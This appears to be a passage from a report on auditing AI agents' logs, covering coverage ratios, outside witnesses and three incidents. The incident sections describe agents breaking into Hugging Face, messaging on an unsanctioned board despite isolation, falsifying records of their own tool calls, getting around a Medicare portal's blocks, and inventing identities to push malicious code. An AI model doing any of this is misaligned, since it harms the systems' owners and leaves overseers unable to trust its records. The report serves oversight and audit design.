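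Suppose the suppliers' invoices for one month show 200 orders, and the purchasing company's policy requires a record of each. If the finance department finds matching log entries for 190, coverage is 190 ÷ 200 = 0.95, and it has ten orders to look into. If it had taken the expected number from the log itself, coverage would have been 190 ÷ 190 = 1.00, because the missing orders would have been absent from both numbers. Brömme therefore warns against inferring the expected number, N_expected, only from the log.

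An independent count is easier to get for some events than for others. Invoices provide a count of orders, and a mail server provides a count of emails. Notes in the agent's memory and requests that the company's own gate stops leave no record outside the company. For some events, the company can work out the expected number from its procedures. If the gate must compare every order with the $5,000 limit, 200 orders should have produced 200 comparisons.

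Brömme points out that a coverage of 1.00 does not prove that the log is complete, because the ratio includes only events that someone expected. It also gives every missing record equal weight. Ten orders that went unrecorded during a network failure are a nuisance, but ten missing orders that were all just under $5,000 would suggest that someone had removed them. The ratio doesn't reveal surplus entries either. If the log also contained five orders that appear on no invoice, which might be unbilled, cancelled or invented, coverage would still be 0.95.

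### A record the agent does not write

Before accepting a claim that all of an agent's actions complied with a policy, an auditor needs evidence that no violation went unrecorded. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a record of every relevant action that is not written by the agent or the team running it, such as suppliers' confirmations or the log of a gateway that every order must pass through.

The auditor should compare the agent's log with third parties' confirmations in both directions. Tracing each confirmation to the log reveals orders the agent didn't record, and tracing each log entry to a confirmation reveals recorded orders that never happened. Financial auditors already trace third parties' confirmations into a company's books, but there are no confirmations to compare with an agent's log unless someone arranges to collect them.

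Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim such as "every order above $5,000 in March had a manager's approval":

- contradicted, if the records, including a complete list of approvals, establish that at least one order broke the policy;
- supported, if there is evidence that the records captured every such order, and each one complied;
- undecidable in all other cases, with the auditor naming the record that is missing.

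In a hypothetical email case, a firm's signed, hash-chained log shows three outside emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that it doesn't log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Comparing the records reveals the gap but can't explain it, because the gateway identifies only a shared account. The verdict on the fourth email is therefore undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

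This rule could reward a firm for losing its records, since "undecidable" looks better than "contradicted". In another part of the example, the firm loses an hour of its approval log during a move to new storage. Zhao and colleagues say the auditor should report the lost log as a fault in itself, but should not report a violation for an email from that hour. A customer could still refuse to rely on an undecidable claim. Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when the record can't settle a claim.

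Perhaps few companies can make such a comparison at present. *Hearsay* (2026), the paper in which Dai and colleagues planted omissions and fabrications in an agent's log, examined sixteen frameworks for running agents. In all sixteen, only the harness, the software that runs the agent, wrote the record.

The paper also tested how much a reader can learn from such a record alone. Five harnesses ran fourteen tasks, and language models from three vendors and a panel of people read the results. Readers could identify what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten. But the best reader noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made to a record, and the two readers that identified faults most often could not tell what a harness had left out. A log that is very useful to a developer who trusts it can therefore be of little use to a customer who doesn't.

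The researchers' sandbox kept a second record of everything that passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the two records revealed both omissions and additions. A company would need to find someone to keep such a record, and another source, such as the supplier, to learn what a tool did after the agent called it.

### Outside witnesses

Using an outside witness takes less storage than keeping a second full record. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small open-source program by Brian Kuan that runs inside an agent and writes a hash-chained line for each tool call, model call, data access and approval. A witness outside the company's control periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash.

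Suppose the witness stores a count of 3,000 on Monday evening and 6,000 on Tuesday evening. If the company later deletes one of Tuesday's entries and recomputes the chain, its log for those two days will have 5,999 entries and end in a different hash from the one the witness holds.

A witness only partly solves the problem that a log can't prove every record was written, although Help Net Security presents it as the solution. A witness can't detect an action that was never logged, or an entry that the company deleted before the evening's count. Zhao and colleagues proved that signatures and hash chains cannot reveal an omitted action, and their proof also applies to a witness's checkpoint, because the checkpoint covers only the entries that the company submits.

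Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service. The argument for an outside witness still holds, since customers have little reason to trust one that the company runs itself. But he also says that vendors adopt the program because it helps them close deals, so the companies paying the witness may be the ones whose logs it checks. A buyer should ask who pays the witness and whether it would report a drop in the count.

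### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Both companies published accounts, and outside researchers examined OpenAI's records.

Hugging Face found the intrusion through its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes what the intruder had done but states that the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI had transcripts of its agents' runs but did not yet know that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was affected too. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials it had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. The credentials linked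 the two companies' records of the attack, and OpenAI realised only then that both were investigating the same incident.

The first disclosure describes the "full attacker action log" as containing more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published eleven days later, is more cautious. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), refers to about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover". According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later estimated that the attack lasted about four and a half days, including two and a half inside its own systems, though people often describe it as lasting five.

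Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside computer, and compared them with its own platform's logs. It retrieved only some of the agents' logs, and the summary does not include the number missing. The 17,600 actions are therefore only the ones Hugging Face found, and their share of the total cannot be calculated from the summary. Hugging Face's own logs might contain actions missing from the retrieved logs, but only those that touched its systems, so the account is probably most complete for the time the agents spent there.

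OpenAI's records allowed a better estimate of coverage. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

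The board's contents were stored separately from the transcripts of the agents' runs, so the researchers could compare the two. They sampled 100 messages from the board and searched about 1,300 transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the margin of error for that estimate is about six percentage points. Some transcripts ended early, and others had gaps where the agents' computing environment had reset.

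The board was also incomplete. OpenAI estimated that it held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages the agents sent through the same internal service, and the transcripts showed that agents had also shared files elsewhere, so each record revealed gaps in the other. The count also depends on what the researchers treated as one message, because most of the board's 1.2 million entries were fragments of about 6,000 files.

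The transcripts also didn't record when each action happened, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate the times. They checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved the exact times. More seriously, agents had falsified the record of some of their own tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the researchers found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out better-hidden ones. The company's own record of an agent is therefore less independent of the agent than it appears.

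The different records also led to different explanations of the attack. Hugging Face, which mainly had records of the agents' actions, believed the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues had more evidence because they could also read the agents' messages and reasoning, and they thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

But reading that evidence took a lot of work. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that reconstructing the 17,600 actions by hand was "impractical". Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits and had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the reading. They report that the model made errors they did not notice for some time.

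### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had got around the site's blocks. He also said OpenAI did not notify the responsible agency, Services Australia, until 10 September, when it emailed the agency's public mailbox.

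OpenAI's own record revealed the access. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI found the access while reviewing its agents' runs and had noted it by 12 August. The evidence had therefore existed for up to eight weeks before anyone recognised what it meant. OpenAI then took another 29 days to send the email, a delay that more detailed logging would not have shortened.

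If notice comes late, the other side may also have deleted its evidence. The email arrived 84 days after the access. A website that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had none left to compare with OpenAI's account, and one that deleted them after 90 days would have had six days to save them. Services Australia may keep its logs for longer, but many companies do not.

Albanese said there was no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal Medicare information. By the standard of Zhao and colleagues, this is a weaker claim than saying the agent had not reached any. To support the stronger claim, investigators would need a record of every file the agent opened, preferably the portal's own log. Asianet Newsable's report does not identify the records behind his statement.

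### A test at the AI Security Institute

Infosecurity Magazine reported that an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The agent invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code. The Institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and its staff contained the incident within an hour.

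In this case, the incident was discovered through records of network traffic, which the organisation running the test kept and monitored as the test ran. Such traffic shows that something unusual is happening, but usually not why. Someone would have to read the agent's messages to learn that it had invented people. The maintainer would have copies of the messages he received, but he could not tell from them that the senders did not exist. The agent's transcript might make that obvious.

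The quick response shows the advantage of monitoring a run as it happens over reviewing it weeks later. It does not show that the Institute logs more than OpenAI, since a small team watching a planned test has an easier job than a developer with tens of thousands of agents running at once.

### Reports by the parties involved

Most of what is known about these incidents comes from organisations with something at stake. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from their report. It first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. A search like that can miss agents that helped to prepare the attack without taking any of those steps. After the researchers pointed out that the data might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had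 used the message board, including some the researchers already had. The researchers say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit considering whether harsh treatment might discourage other developers from inviting investigators.

OpenAI states in its technical report that its product safeguards would have recognised the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not check the report's claims. The other parties also have interests. Hugging Face had customers to reassure, and the Australian government had reason to emphasise OpenAI's delay. Statements that embarrass the organisation making them, such as OpenAI's admission that its agents carried out the attack, deserve more trust than those that excuse it.

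Three incidents cannot show how common such incidents are, even if the reports are honest. These became public because someone noticed them, and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. Two involved agents from the same developer, and at least two took place during tests, with tasks quite unlike buying office chairs. One case is still enough to refute a general claim by showing, for example, that supposedly isolated agents can find a way to communicate, or that a developer can hold the evidence of an incident for weeks without recognising it. But the incidents cannot show that a particular capture policy would have prevented the harm.

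### Whether a capture policy would have named the steps

The table uses the incidents to test two of the proposed rules for what to record. It applies Brömme's capture classes, and Koch and Wellbrock's rule for actions with outside effects, to the steps that proved significant.

| Step | Mandatory or risk-based under Brömme's policy | Full evidence under Koch and Wellbrock's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave messages for one another in a shared internal service | Risk-based, as unusual communication between agents | Yes, if the software recognises that a message changes the service |
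| Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | Mandatory, as access to an external system | Yes, for every step that changes something there |
| The Medicare portal refuses an agent's requests | Mandatory, as access to an external system, and risk-based if the failures repeat | No |
| The agent opens non-public files on the portal | Mandatory, as access to an external system | No, because reading changes nothing |
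| An agent writes to a maintainer under invented names | Mandatory, as access to an external system | Yes |

Brömme's policy covers every step, but mainly because its entry for external systems is so broad. An agent researching public spending may open hundreds of web pages, and the policy requires a record of each one. The non-public files would be recorded among all the others, with nothing to draw attention to them. Koch and Wellbrock's rule is more selective and misses the Medicare case completely, because the agent only read files.

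The message board is difficult for both rules because the agents had a legitimate reason to use the service that carried it. Software that classifies requests by the tool they use would have labelled the messages routine. If a short line had been recorded for every action, a person or program could have noticed the pattern later.

Someone would still have had to look at the records. In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, OpenAI had transcripts of the significant steps before it understood what had happened. A company can't read every transcript, but it can search its short log entries for suspicious sequences, such as a refusal followed in the same task by a successful request to the same destination. That search might have singled out the Medicare run in June if the log had recorded the refusals. It would find nothing for step 7 of the purchasing case, because the agent went to an approved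 supplier after the refusal.
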